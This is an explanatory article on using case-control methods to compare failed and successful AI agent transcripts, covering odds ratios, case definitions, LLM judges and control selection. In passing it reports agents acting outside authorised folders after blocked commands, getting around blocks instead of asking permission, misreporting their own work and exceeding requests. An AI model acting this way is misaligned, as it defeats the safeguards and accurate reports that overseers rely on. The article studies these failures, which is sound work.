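# Comparing Failed and Successful AI Agent Transcripts to Find Risk Factors for Failure

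## What it means to compare failed and successful agent runs

Researchers compare failed and successful agent runs to look for risk factors, which are conditions or behaviours that are more common in the runs where an AI agent goes on to fail. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) describes AI agents as language models that reason about tasks and use external tools to pursue goals. The model runs a command, edits a file or opens a web page, reads the result, and decides what to do next. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The software around the model usually records each step of the run in a transcript, which contains the messages, the tool calls and their results. Many papers call the transcript a "trajectory" or a "trace". Different agents use different log formats, so researchers often convert the logs to a common format first. *Failure as a Process*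 (2026) recounts that Bouzenia and colleagues turned 120 transcripts into sequences of thought, action and result.

Running agents and waiting for them to fail is a slow way to study the failures that people worry about most. An agent may delete data nobody asked it to touch only once in many hundreds of runs, and someone would have to read the uneventful runs as well. Medicine has the same problem with disease. In *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, the statistician Jerome Cornfield pointed out that the risk of any one disease in any one year is small, so a study that follows healthy people forward must include a great many of them, usually for several years. In a case-control study, investigators instead start with people who already have the disease, add some who do not, and look back at how the two groups lived. The same procedure works on transcripts of failed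 and successful runs.

Finding risk factors for failure requires successful runs as well as failed ones. If half of the failed runs contain a certain error message, that matters only if far fewer than half of the successful runs contain it. Collections of incident reports lack this comparison group. Jiang and Colditz note that such reports can identify harmful events but cannot provide rates or valid comparisons without a defined population at risk.

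### An invented population

The arithmetic is easier to follow when every number is known, so the example below uses an invented population of agent sessions.

Suppose a company's coding agent works through 100,000 sessions. Each session counts as one run, and in each the agent has permission to work in a single folder. In 18,000 sessions, the system blocks a command the agent tries to run. The failure of interest is a later action outside the authorised folder, such as editing a file elsewhere on the machine.

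| | Failed | Did not fail | All sessions | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met a blocked command | 680 | 17,320 | 18,000 | 3.778% |
| Met no blocked command | 660 | 81,340 | 82,000 | 0.805% |
| All sessions | 1,340 | 98,660 | 100,000 | 1.340% |

In epidemiology, an exposure is any condition or behaviour that might raise or lower the chance of the outcome. Here the exposure is the blocked command, and the cases are the 1,340 runs that failed. Controls are comparison runs that the investigator samples to estimate how common the exposure is in the population that produced the cases, called the source population. The source population consists of all the runs that would have counted as cases if they had failed, which here means all 100,000.

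Two numbers sum up the table. The risk ratio is the probability of failure in exposed sessions divided by the probability in unexposed ones:

(680 / 18,000) ÷ (660 / 82,000) = 4.69

So a session with a blocked command is 4.69 times as likely to fail. The odds ratio works with odds, which are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not. Among the cases the odds of exposure are 680 to 660, or 1.03. Among the sessions that did not fail they are 17,320 to 81,340, or 0.213. Dividing the first by the second gives

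(680 / 660) ÷ (17,320 / 81,340) = 4.84

The odds ratio is less intuitive than the risk ratio, and here it is slightly higher, but an investigator can estimate it without reading 100,000 transcripts. Suppose she takes all 1,340 cases and draws 1,340 controls at random from the sessions that did not fail. About 235 of those controls will contain a blocked command and about 1,105 will not. Apart from sampling error, the odds of exposure among the controls are again 0.213, and the odds ratio is again 4.84.

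She has read 2,680 transcripts. At ten minutes each, that took about 450 hours, while reading the whole population would have taken more than 16,000. A random sample of 2,680 sessions would have included only about 36 failures, making her estimate much less precise. With 1,340 cases and 1,340 controls, the 95% confidence interval (the usual allowance for chance) around 4.84 runs from about 4.1 to 5.8. With the random sample, it would run from about 2.5 to 9.4.

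All this assumes that finding the failures is easy and learning what came before them is hard, which is often true. A script can flag every write outside a folder. It could also find blocked commands, but a reader has to judge whether the agent had understood the restriction or had already given up on the permitted route.

Neither ratio shows that blocked commands cause failures. Hard tasks may make agents more likely both to try unusual commands, some of which the system refuses, and to look outside the folder. Task difficulty would then be a confounder, a common cause of the exposure and the failure that can create an association between them or distort an existing one. The table combines easy and hard tasks, so 4.69 correctly describes the association in this population but may be a poor guide to what would happen if the company removed the blocks.

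### Where the method comes from

The case-control design is older than the statistics used to analyze it. In *Case-Control Studies*, Breslow traces it back at least to 1843, when Guy compared the occupations of men who had pulmonary consumption with those of men who had other diseases. The design became famous in 1950, when three groups published studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer. Breslow still considers the British study a model of how to conduct one.

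For *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill asked twenty London hospitals to notify them of cancer patients. Interviewers questioned 709 people with lung cancer. For each, they also questioned a control patient with another disease, who was of the same sex and five-year age group and in the same hospital at about the same time. Doll and Hill counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker. Among the men, 647 of the 649 with lung cancer were smokers, as were 622 of the 649 controls.

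The odds ratio for smoking is 14, although the percentages of smokers, 99.7% of the male cases and 95.8% of the male controls, look close because nearly every man in postwar London smoked. The ratio depends heavily on there being only two non-smokers among the cases; with five, it would be 5.6. The evidence on how much the men smoked is more robust. Among male smokers, 26.0% of those with lung cancer had smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

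Much of the paper tests other explanations for the result. The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer, and where, so they might have pressed those with lung cancer harder about their smoking. But because of mistaken hospital notifications, they had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. The recorded smoking habits of these people did not differ significantly from those of the other patients without the disease, which is evidence against biased interviewing. Doll and Hill also rejected the idea that the disease caused the smoking, because the habit came first. They could think of no common cause that would produce a habit and then, 20 to 50 years later, a cancer. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease.

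Critics could still say that nobody had measured any risk. The study showed how common smoking was among the sick, but doctors wanted to know how common sickness was among smokers. Cornfield had taken up the subject after reading the 1950 papers, according to Johns Hopkins' biographical page *Jerome Cornfield*, and in 1951 he supplied the missing step. His argument, as Breslow sets it out, needs only the four inner cells of a table like the one above: *a* (exposed, failed), *b* (exposed, did not fail), *c* (unexposed, failed) and *d* (unexposed, did not fail).

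- Looking forward, the odds of failure are *a/b* with the exposure and *c/d* without it. Their ratio is *ad/bc*.
- Looking backward, the odds of exposure are *a/c* among the failures and *b/d* among the rest. Their ratio is also *ad/bc*.

The two odds ratios are equal, which is also why a small sample of controls is enough. Reading only one in seventy of the sessions that did not fail divides both *b* and *d* by about seventy, and that factor cancels in the odds ratio as long as the sampling does not favour exposed or unexposed sessions.

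What remains is the gap between the odds ratio and the risk ratio. In the later paper Cornfield writes *P* for the share of the population with the disease, *p*₁ for the share of the diseased who have the exposure, and *p*₂ for the share of the others who have it. The exact ratio of the two risks is then

*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁) × [(1 − *p*₁)*P* + (1 − *p*₂)(1 − *P*)] / [*p*₁*P* + *p*₂(1 − *P*)]

The long fraction is the number of unexposed people divided by the number of exposed people in the whole population. When *P* is small, almost everyone is free of the disease, so the same ratio among healthy people, (1 − *p*₂)/*p*₂, is nearly equal to it. In the invented population, the exact ratio is 82,000/18,000, or 4.56, and the approximation is 81,340/17,320, or 4.70. Multiplying each by the 1.03 from the cases gives the risk ratio of 4.69 and the odds ratio of 4.84. The approximation is good because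 only 1.34% of sessions fail, and it gets worse as failure becomes more common.

Cornfield also showed how to recover the risks themselves. An investigator who has only the case-control sample but knows from another source that 1.34% of all sessions fail can calculate that the risk of failure is about 3.8% after a blocked command and 0.8% without one.

### The same idea in software

Programmers arrived at a similar comparison through debugging. A program with a bug fails on some inputs and works on others, so they can look for what the failing runs have in common that the passing runs lack.

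*Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, by Jones, Harrold and Stasko, describes Tarantula, a tool that makes this comparison for single lines of code. Tarantula colours each line on a scale from green to red by comparing the percentage of passing tests that execute it with the percentage of failing tests that do. The paper's example is a short program that should return the middle one of three numbers. Five tests pass and one fails. The faulty line runs in the failing test and in only one of the five passing tests (100% against 20%), so it is the reddest line in the program. In epidemiological terms, the failing test is a case and executing the line is the exposure. The tool compares percentages because a test suite may hold far more passing tests than failing ones, and raw counts would make almost any line look safe.

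Liblit, Naik and colleagues, in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, went further in 2005 with a method for software already in users' hands. Extra code in the program checks thousands of simple conditions, such as whether a variable equals zero, and usually samples only about one check in a hundred so as not to slow things down. Each run then sends back a report of which conditions came up true and whether the run failed. For each condition the method computes three scores:

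- *Failure* is the share of runs that failed among those where the condition was true.
- *Context* is the share that failed among those where the program checked the condition at all, true or not.
- *Increase* is Failure minus Context.

Subtracting Context keeps the method from selecting conditions that appear only in runs already certain to fail. In one of the paper's examples, the bug is an empty pointer, which makes the program take a branch that sets *x* to zero and then crash on the next line. Every run in which *x* is zero at that point fails, so the condition's Failure score is 1.0. But every run that gets that far fails anyway, so Context is also 1.0, Increase is zero, and the method drops the condition. In the invented population, a blocked command has a Failure score of 3.78%. If every session counts as checked, Context is 1.34% and Increase is 2.44 percentage points.

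Liblit and colleagues also ran into something like a confounder. In many programs, conditions that indicate a long command line rank near the top, because a user who sets more options makes the program run more of its unusual code paths. These conditions predict failure well but don't help find any particular bug. Their method is not strictly a case-control study and can compute risks directly, because reports arrive from both successful and failed runs and nobody samples them by outcome.

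Alshehri's later thesis, *Explanatory and Causality Analysis in Software Engineering* (2018), used an explicit case-control design. It compared source files that had faults after release (cases) with fault-free files (controls), matched on number of lines. To Alshehri's knowledge, it was the first use of the design in software engineering. In one release of Eclipse, a programming environment, a larger number of developers on a file was associated with an odds ratio of 2.05 for later faults, and in the next release he studied, the odds ratio was 7.33. Such a large difference between two releases of the same product is a reason to be careful with any single odds ratio. Alshehri also calls nearly every measurement in his models a "confounder", including the ones whose effects he wants to estimate.

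### Case-control, cohort and experiment

The main alternatives to a case-control study are the cohort study and the experiment. Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues (2007), in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, define a cohort study as one in which investigators first record people's exposures, then follow them over time to see who develops the outcome. Jiang and Colditz have run cohort studies of AI agents. In an experiment, the investigator also decides who gets the exposure, preferably at random.

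| | Case-control study | Cohort study | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Failed runs and a sample of comparison runs | Runs with and without the exposure | Runs to which the investigator assigns the exposure at random |
| Then finds out | How common the exposure was in each group | How many runs in each group fail | How many runs in each group fail |
| Gives directly | Odds ratio | Risks and risk ratio | Risks and risk ratio |
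| In the invented population | Read 1,340 cases and 1,340 controls | Read a large share of the 100,000 sessions | Start new sessions and block a command in half of them |
| Main trouble | Confounding, and bias in how runs and records reach the study | Confounding, and size when failure is rare | Size when failure is rare, and exposures that nobody can assign |

The first two columns differ less for agents than they do in medicine. A company that keeps all its transcripts can list every session and draw its controls from that list, whereas Doll and Hill could not list everyone who might have ended up in a London hospital with lung cancer. Epidemiologists call this design a nested case-control study, and Breslow treats it as the model for all other case-control studies.

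### Agent studies without the name

Studies that compare agents' failures with their successes often follow the logic of a case-control study, though they rarely use the name. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compares the length of failed and successful runs on two sets of software-repair tasks. It finds that failed runs are longer for every agent, by 12.6% to 82.5% depending on the agent and the task set. Length is the exposure here, and task difficulty is an obvious possible confounder.

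*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) comes closer to the classical case-control design. It compares 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though the correct fix was small, with 25 tasks that every agent solved and that had similarly small fixes, using 90 features. In effect, the unsolved tasks are the cases and the solved tasks are the controls, matched by the size of the fix. It also compares resolved and failed runs, first within one agent and then within one task, because agents differ in ability and tasks in difficulty.

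Some comparisons don't involve counting. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to go through successful and failed runs step by step, find where they diverge, and write instructions on what the agent should do and avoid next time. This can reveal exposures nobody had thought of, but finding out whether any of them is more common among failures requires going back to the transcripts and counting how often each one occurs in failed and successful runs.

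## Deciding which runs count as failures

An investigator has to decide which runs failed before counting how often a behaviour occurs in failed and successful runs. This step wasn't needed for the invented population, because its 1,340 failures were known from the start. For real runs, the investigator needs a case definition, which is a test that sorts runs into cases and non-cases. Researchers who study agents use four main kinds of case definition.

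| A run is a case if | The definition misses | It wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| it fails a benchmark's test | Harm done on the way to a correct result, and incomplete work that a weak test passes | Correct work that an overly strict test rejects |
| the user pushes back | Failures the user never noticed or quietly fixed | Complaints about things the agent could not have known |
| its logged actions break a rule | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Harmless actions that match the rule |
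| an LLM judge (a language model that labels transcripts) flags it | Failures that the judge cannot see or has no category for | Sound runs, at a rate that depends on the model and the prompt |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a definition flags, and papers on LLM judges usually call it recall. Specificity is the share of successful runs that the definition does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really failed.

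### Failed tests

A coding benchmark typically runs automated tests on the agent's final code. This takes little effort, but the tests are often wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Experienced engineers judged 249 of them (34.1%) to be broken, and a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so correct work failed. Others checked so little that incomplete work passed.

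Broken tests distort the set of failed runs most, and this is the set a study draws its cases from. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed in an older benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Such tests can make a solved task look unsolved, so a study that takes its cases from tasks no agent solved, as *Beyond Resolution Rates* does, should check the tests first.

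### Task failure and unsafe behaviour are different outcomes

Even a perfect test only shows whether the agent completed the task. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models as customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and shop requests with written policies. An LLM judge then checked the runs on six points, such as whether the agent had obeyed the policy and whether its statements matched the data it had retrieved. The judge found that roughly 27% to 78% of the successful runs broke at least one requirement, depending on the model and the type of request. The researchers read all 131 of the flagged runs from the airline tasks and confirmed violations in about 94% of them.

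Not all of these runs were unsafe, since the six points include leaving a question unanswered. But some agents took actions that the policy forbids, and a study of task failure would count those runs as successes. The choice of outcome can also change which model ranks higher. On shop requests, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% vs. 61%), but Kimi succeeded without a violation more often (27% vs. 16%).

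Some behaviours probably have opposite effects on task failure and unsafe behaviour. An agent that stops at a blocked command and asks for permission may never finish its task, while one that finds a way around the block may finish it. Stopping would then look like a risk factor for task failure but protective against unsafe behaviour. A study that counted both outcomes as "failure" might find no association with stopping, so each outcome needs its own study with its own cases.

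### Pushback from users

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no test to show that a run failed, but users' complaints can often be used instead. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, in which developers worked with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code in a code editor or at the command line. It counts something as misalignment only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back.

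A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole and extracted 29,896 episodes, with quotations as evidence. It then checked whether the evidence supported each claim and kept 16,118 episodes, or 53.9%. In about two fifths of the rejected episodes, the model had mostly criticised conduct that the developer never objected to. The rest depended on things the log could not show. Often the model had claimed that the agent skipped a step, when the agent might have done it outside the recorded chat.

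Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93% as genuine. In a check of 30 sessions for missed episodes, the average score was 1.77 out of 2. The second pass was clearly useful. When the researchers removed its list of typical errors, it kept many more episodes, and 27 of the 30 new ones they read were false.

The most common symptom was violating a constraint the developer had stated (38.3% of episodes). Agents misread the developer's intent in 27.0% of episodes, reported inaccurately on their own work in 22.6% and wrote faulty code in 17.8%. They misdiagnosed the project in 11.6%, did work beyond the request in 10.2% and issued badly formed commands in 2.9%. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several symptoms.

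GPT-5.4 also assigned these labels. Two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes, then resolved their disagreements to produce a reference for measuring GPT-5.4's accuracy. For two labels that apply only to some episodes, they used separate samples of about 30.

| Label | Accuracy of the LLM judge | Agreement between the two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the problem was resolved | 0.96 | 0.92 |
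| Who resolved it | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Where the damage fell | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Symptom | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cause | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Severity of the damage | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The judge is least accurate on severity, which matters most for safety. By its labels, 90.5% of episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work not yet saved to the project's history. A random sample of 100 episodes would usually contain none of these 11, so the figure of 0.64 is almost no evidence of how well the judge recognises the worst failures.

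Defining failure by pushback also misses cases where a developer undoes an edit without comment. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that only 59.4% of the code agents wrote survived into the versions developers saved. People deleted another 29.8%. Some of them surely complained first, but they didn't have to. Other users never notice the problem. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) has a category for conversations in which the user seems satisfied, and may even thank the AI, although the output was wrong.

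These gaps are uneven. Tang and colleagues point out that developers are more likely to comment on a broken instruction than on a small coding error they can fix themselves. Anything that makes users more watchful can also look like a risk factor. Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per user turn, compared with 0.051 at the command line, and part of that difference may be because people in an editor see more of what the agent does.

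Suppose that in the invented population, a blocked command makes users more watchful, so that they notice 90% of later actions outside the folder, compared with 60% of such actions in other sessions. Even with no false complaints, the odds ratio rises from 4.84 to 7.25.

An analyst who counts pushback as failure can also blame the agent for the user's own omissions. Tang and colleagues' judge traced 15.4% of episodes to ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent instructions.

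### Rules applied to logged actions

A rule can flag failures without anyone watching the run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the files in a repository before and after a run and flags any that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. Running a program can also change files as a side effect, so the researchers still had to filter out temporary caches and inspect changes to non-code files by hand.

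A rule also treats trivial and serious matches alike. On code-writing tasks, for example, the rule for detecting unwanted changes to the user's input compares only docstrings, the explanatory notes attached to functions. One agent running GPT-5 made unwanted docstring changes in 50.5% of samples, which is less serious than changing the code itself that often.

In the invented population, a script that flags every write outside the folder would include harmless temporary files. It could also miss a write made by a program that the agent launched, if the log recorded only the launch. Adding rules can reduce the number of missed failures but can also create false alarms. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested eight rules on a simulated customer-support desk. They caught every fault of four types and none of two others. A ninth rule, which fixed the order of the steps, caught all 50 faults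 of one of the missed types. It also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a model-driven agent that the first eight rules had passed.

### Verdicts by an LLM judge

An LLM judge can apply definitions too loose for a script, such as "misled the customer". But the judge's recall can be very misleading, and Mohammadi's experiment shows why. A scripted agent handled refund requests correctly. A program then changed one step of a correct run, for instance by issuing the refund without checking the customer's eligibility, and replayed it. Every faulty run therefore had a "clean parent", the same run without the fault. The final set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

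One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types leave that reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean runs they were made from just as often. An 8-billion-parameter judge that was given every step had the highest recall, 99%, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs.

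Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean parents from the flag rate on the faulty runs. The difference is zero for the first judge on those four fault types, and about zero for the second judge overall. When the 14-billion-parameter model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself, missing 41 of 50 runs in which the agent had added an invented promise.

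Injected faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. In 60 new runs where a model controlled the agent, the rules and an outcome check found 13 failures. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of them.

Judges in real products make both kinds of error. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the automatic quality gate flagged none of them. The judge had often described such problems in its notes. In 220 conversations, 114 notes concerned order confirmations or the shopping cart, but the scoring form had no category for either, so 113 of them ended up under "brand voice". The gate also did not use the scores.

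Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, found the opposite problem with judges of single answers in an educational product. A second judge re-examined 140,000 reported failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The second judge may also have been wrong, but few investigators would want to base a study on unconfirmed failures.

### What labelling errors do to the odds ratio

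False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, whether or not a session contains a blocked command. If a fraction *p* of sessions in a group really failed, the judge flags a fraction

*p*\* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

In the invented population, that gives:

- with a blocked command, 0.90 × 680 + 0.01 × 17,320 = 785.2 flagged sessions
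- without one, 0.90 × 660 + 0.01 × 81,340 = 1,407.4 flagged sessions

The judge flags about 2,193 sessions, and about 987 of them, or 45%, did not fail. If the investigator treats all the flagged sessions as cases and the rest as non-cases, the odds ratio is

(785.2 / 1,407.4) ÷ (17,214.8 / 80,592.6) = 2.61

instead of 4.84. The false cases are ordinary sessions, and only 18% of them contain a blocked command, compared with 51% of the real failures. Mixing the two brings the share down to 36%.

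| Sensitivity | Specificity | Sessions flagged | Flagged wrongly | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,340 | 0% | 4.84 |
| 50% | 100% | 670 | 0% | 4.76 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1,305 | 8% | 4.36 |
| 90% | 99% | 2,193 | 45% | 2.61 |
| 90% | 95% | 6,139 | 80% | 1.48 |

Missing half of the failures barely changes the odds ratio, as long as the judge misses the same share with and without the exposure, though the estimate is less precise because there are fewer cases. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* (Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in simulations. When the test for infection had perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both groups, the typical error in the odds ratio was at most 3%. At 99% specificity, it was between 8% and 38%, always towards finding no effect. In those simulations,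 20% of the unvaccinated were infected, which is far higher than the failure rate here.

In principle an investigator can undo the error by solving the formula for *p*:

*p* = (*p*\* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a judge's raw scores for its sensitivity and specificity. Applied separately to sessions with and without a blocked command, the formula recovers the odds ratio of 4.84 exactly, but only if the sensitivity and specificity are both right. Assuming a specificity of 98.5% gives an odds ratio of 13.6, while assuming 99.5% gives 3.3. Few validation studies are large enough to distinguish between these two specificities. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

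### Getting the cases right

It is safer to confirm every flagged session. Reading all 2,193 at ten minutes each would take about 365 hours. That would remove the 987 false alarms, leave 1,206 real failures and bring the odds ratio back to 4.82. The 134 failures that the judge missed would remain among nearly 98,000 other sessions, too few to change the odds ratio much. The reviewers should see the evidence of the failure, such as the changed files, but preferably not the blocked command, because it could sway any who already suspect that blocks cause failures.

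Stricter judging can reduce the number of flags people have to read. Rohlfs and colleagues changed some judge models, reworded the instructions to flag only clear failures and, for most checks, required several runs of the same judge to agree. Precision on their test set rose from 0.6% to 49%, which means about half of the remaining flags were wrong and people would still have to read them.

The reviewers should also grade severity. Both the judge and the researchers did this poorly in Tang and colleagues' study, so ideally two people should grade each case. Mild and severe failures may have different causes. In that study, damage that was easy to reverse mostly affected code, while 5 of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes affected systems outside the project. If an investigator analyzes mild and severe failures together, the mild cases will determine the result.

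Finally, the investigator should settle on a definition before looking at any exposures. Anyone who tries several definitions and keeps the one with the strongest association will sometimes be keeping a fluke. In *The effect of disease misclassification*, Haley, Dever and colleagues (2023) applied three definitions of Gulf War illness to the same survey of veterans. The strictest covered 13.6% of those deployed and the broadest 41.7%. The excess risk from combining a genetic variant with hearing nerve-gas alarms, beyond their two separate effects, was 7.69 under the strictest definition and 2.92 under the broadest. The researchers attribute the difference to false cases, which fits the arithmetic above. But Haley had helped devise the strictest definition, and the analysis assumes that it includes no false cases.

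If an LLM judge labels the runs, keeping the definition of failure constant also means keeping the same model, version and prompt. Rohlfs and colleagues saw the pass rate on one check fall from 97% to 11% in a day after a vendor upgraded the judge model. In Mohammadi's experiment, the judge that saw only replies flagged up to 76% of the runs with some faults, but no more than 26% when the same model and prompt ran on newer software.

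## Choosing the comparison runs and reading the odds ratio

After finding the cases, the investigator needs runs to compare them with. These controls show how common the exposure is in the source population, so they need to be ordinary members of that population, including the messy ones. It is a mistake to pick only runs in which the agent worked cleanly from start to finish, even though they contrast clearly with the failures.

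*Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) defines controls as people who would have become cases in the study if they had developed the disease. By that definition, a session in which the agent made mistakes, annoyed the user and never finished the task can still be a control, provided it would have been counted as a case if the failure under study had occurred.

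### Exemplary successes make bad controls

Suppose a reviewer looks through the sessions that did not fail and keeps only exemplary ones. She accepts 80% of those without a blocked command but only 40% of those with one, because a refused command looks untidy. Her controls then come from 6,928 sessions with a block and 65,072 without, and the odds ratio is

(680 / 660) ÷ (6,928 / 65,072) = 9.68

That is twice the correct 4.84, even though she misread no transcripts. An exposure unrelated to failure would get an odds ratio of 2 in the same way.

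Psychiatric geneticists call such controls "super-normal." *Assessment and ascertainment in psychiatric molecular genetics* describes how researchers exclude controls who have the disorder under study or other psychiatric disorders, but keep cases who have those other disorders. This uneven screening exaggerates the differences between the groups and can create genetic correlations where none exist.

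Controls can also be unusual by accident. In a study of coffee and pancreatic cancer, the controls were patients the same doctors had hospitalized for other reasons. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* points out that some of them may have had illnesses that made them cut down on coffee. If so, coffee would look dangerous simply because the controls drank unusually little of it.

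The opposite error is to include runs that could never have been cases. Suppose the company also has 50,000 sessions in sealed containers, where the agent cannot reach any other folder, and 60% of them contain a blocked command. If the investigator draws controls from these sessions as well as from the ones that did not fail, the odds ratio drops to

(680 / 660) ÷ (47,320 / 101,340) = 2.21

The right controls also depend on how the cases were found. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans, because the patients were also people who sought care and got the right tests. If the cases are sessions that users complained about, the controls should be sessions whose users would have complained about the same failure. Systematically missing logs cause a related problem.

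Exclusions are fine if they are the same for failed and successful sessions. An investigator may drop every session shorter than five steps, but the results then apply only to longer sessions. Wacholder and colleagues add that the source population doesn't have to represent the general population. A study of one company's coding agent can be valid even if it provides little information about customer-service agents.

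### Three ways to draw the controls

The investigator still has to decide when a run becomes eligible as a control, and this decides what the odds ratio means. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2012), in *Case–control studies: basic concepts*, show why by rearranging the formulas. The risk ratio in the invented population is (680 / 18,000) ÷ (660 / 82,000), which is the same as

(680 / 660) ÷ (18,000 / 82,000)

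The 680 and the 660 come from the cases. The controls are needed only to estimate the second ratio, and a different group of controls gives a different ratio.

Controls can be drawn **from the runs that did not fail**. This method gave the earlier figure of 4.84, the odds ratio of the whole population. The controls estimate the ratio 17,320 / 81,340.

**The investigator can draw controls from all runs as they stood at the start,** without looking at the outcome. About 18 of her 1,340 controls will turn out to be failures, and she should leave them in, because a risk is calculated by dividing by everybody who started, including those who later fell ill. The controls now estimate 18,000 / 82,000, so the odds ratio from the study equals the risk ratio, 4.69. The standard error needs a special formula because some runs count twice, but the same controls can be used to study several kinds of failure,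 such as deleted data and false reports.

**Controls can come from the runs still under way when a case occurs.** If an agent fails at step 40, the investigator draws a control from the sessions that reached step 40 without failing and checks whether that session had met a blocked command by then. A session that fails at step 60 can be a control at step 40, because it was still at risk of failing then. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis of trial data* notes that leaving out such future cases can bias the result. Under conditions described below, this method gives the rate ratio, which is the number of failures per step with the exposure divided by the number per step without it.

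To calculate the rate ratio, suppose that every session lasts 50 steps unless the agent fails, that failures come at step 25 on average, and that any block comes at the start. The sessions with a block then total 883,000 steps and the others 4,083,500, and the rate ratio is 4.76.

| Where the 1,340 controls come from | With a block | Without | Odds ratio in the study | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
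| Runs that did not fail | 235 | 1,105 | 4.84 | Odds ratio |
| All runs at the start | 241 | 1,099 | 4.69 | Risk ratio |
| Runs still under way at each failure | 238 | 1,102 | 4.76 | Rate ratio |

These are average values and don't include random variation. The three results barely differ because failure is rare and all the sessions are about equally long.

The rate ratio also depends on session length. If sessions with a block last 80 steps and the others 50, with failures still halfway through on average, the risk ratio is still 4.69 but the rate ratio is only 2.98, because the longer sessions give the agent more steps in which to fail. Waltoft, Pedersen and colleagues (2015) simulated the same problem with genes in *The importance of distinguishing between the odds ratio and the incidence rate ratio in GWAS*. When a gene variant lengthened people's lives but had no effect on a common disease,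 an ordinary comparison of people with and without the disease still found an association between the variant and the disease. Sampling controls at the moment each case occurred removed the error.

The choice between 4.69 and 2.98 depends on the question. A company deciding which sessions to review needs the risk per session, while someone asking whether a block makes the agent's next steps more dangerous needs the rate.

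Sampling controls from runs still under way does not guarantee that the odds ratio estimates the rate ratio. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* (Kerr, Greenland and colleagues, 2023) explains what else is needed. If the analysis matches each case to the controls drawn at the same time, the exposure must multiply the failure rate by the same factor throughout. If the analysis ignores time, the share of exposed runs must also stay constant. In one of the paper's examples, the exposure multiplies the rate by 2.5 in each of three weeks while more and more people become exposed. The matched odds ratio is 2.50 and the unmatched odds ratio is 2.31. When the factor rises from 1.25 to 5 over the three weeks, the true rate ratio is 3.34, the matched odds ratio is 3.02 and the unmatched odds ratio is 2.61.

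Blocked commands accumulate during a session, so the share of exposed runs is unlikely to stay constant. An investigator who samples this way should therefore keep the step number in the analysis.

### When failure is common

In medicine, the choice among these methods often makes little practical difference because most diseases are rare. But an agent may well fail half of the tasks in a benchmark. Cornfield's approximation is then inaccurate, and the odds ratio can be much higher than the risk ratio.

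The table below keeps the odds ratio at 4.84 and the share of exposed runs at 18%, and only changes how often agents fail.

| Share of all runs that fail | Risk without the exposure | Risk with it | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 4.84 | 4.69 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 25.5% | 4.84 | 3.86 |
| 25% | 18.9% | 52.9% | 4.84 | 2.81 |
| 50% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 4.84 | 1.81 |

An odds ratio of 4.84 can fairly be read as "nearly five times as likely to fail" in the invented population, but that reading is badly wrong for a benchmark where half the runs fail. Drawing the controls from all runs, both failed and successful, avoids this problem because the study then gives the risk ratio of 1.81 directly.

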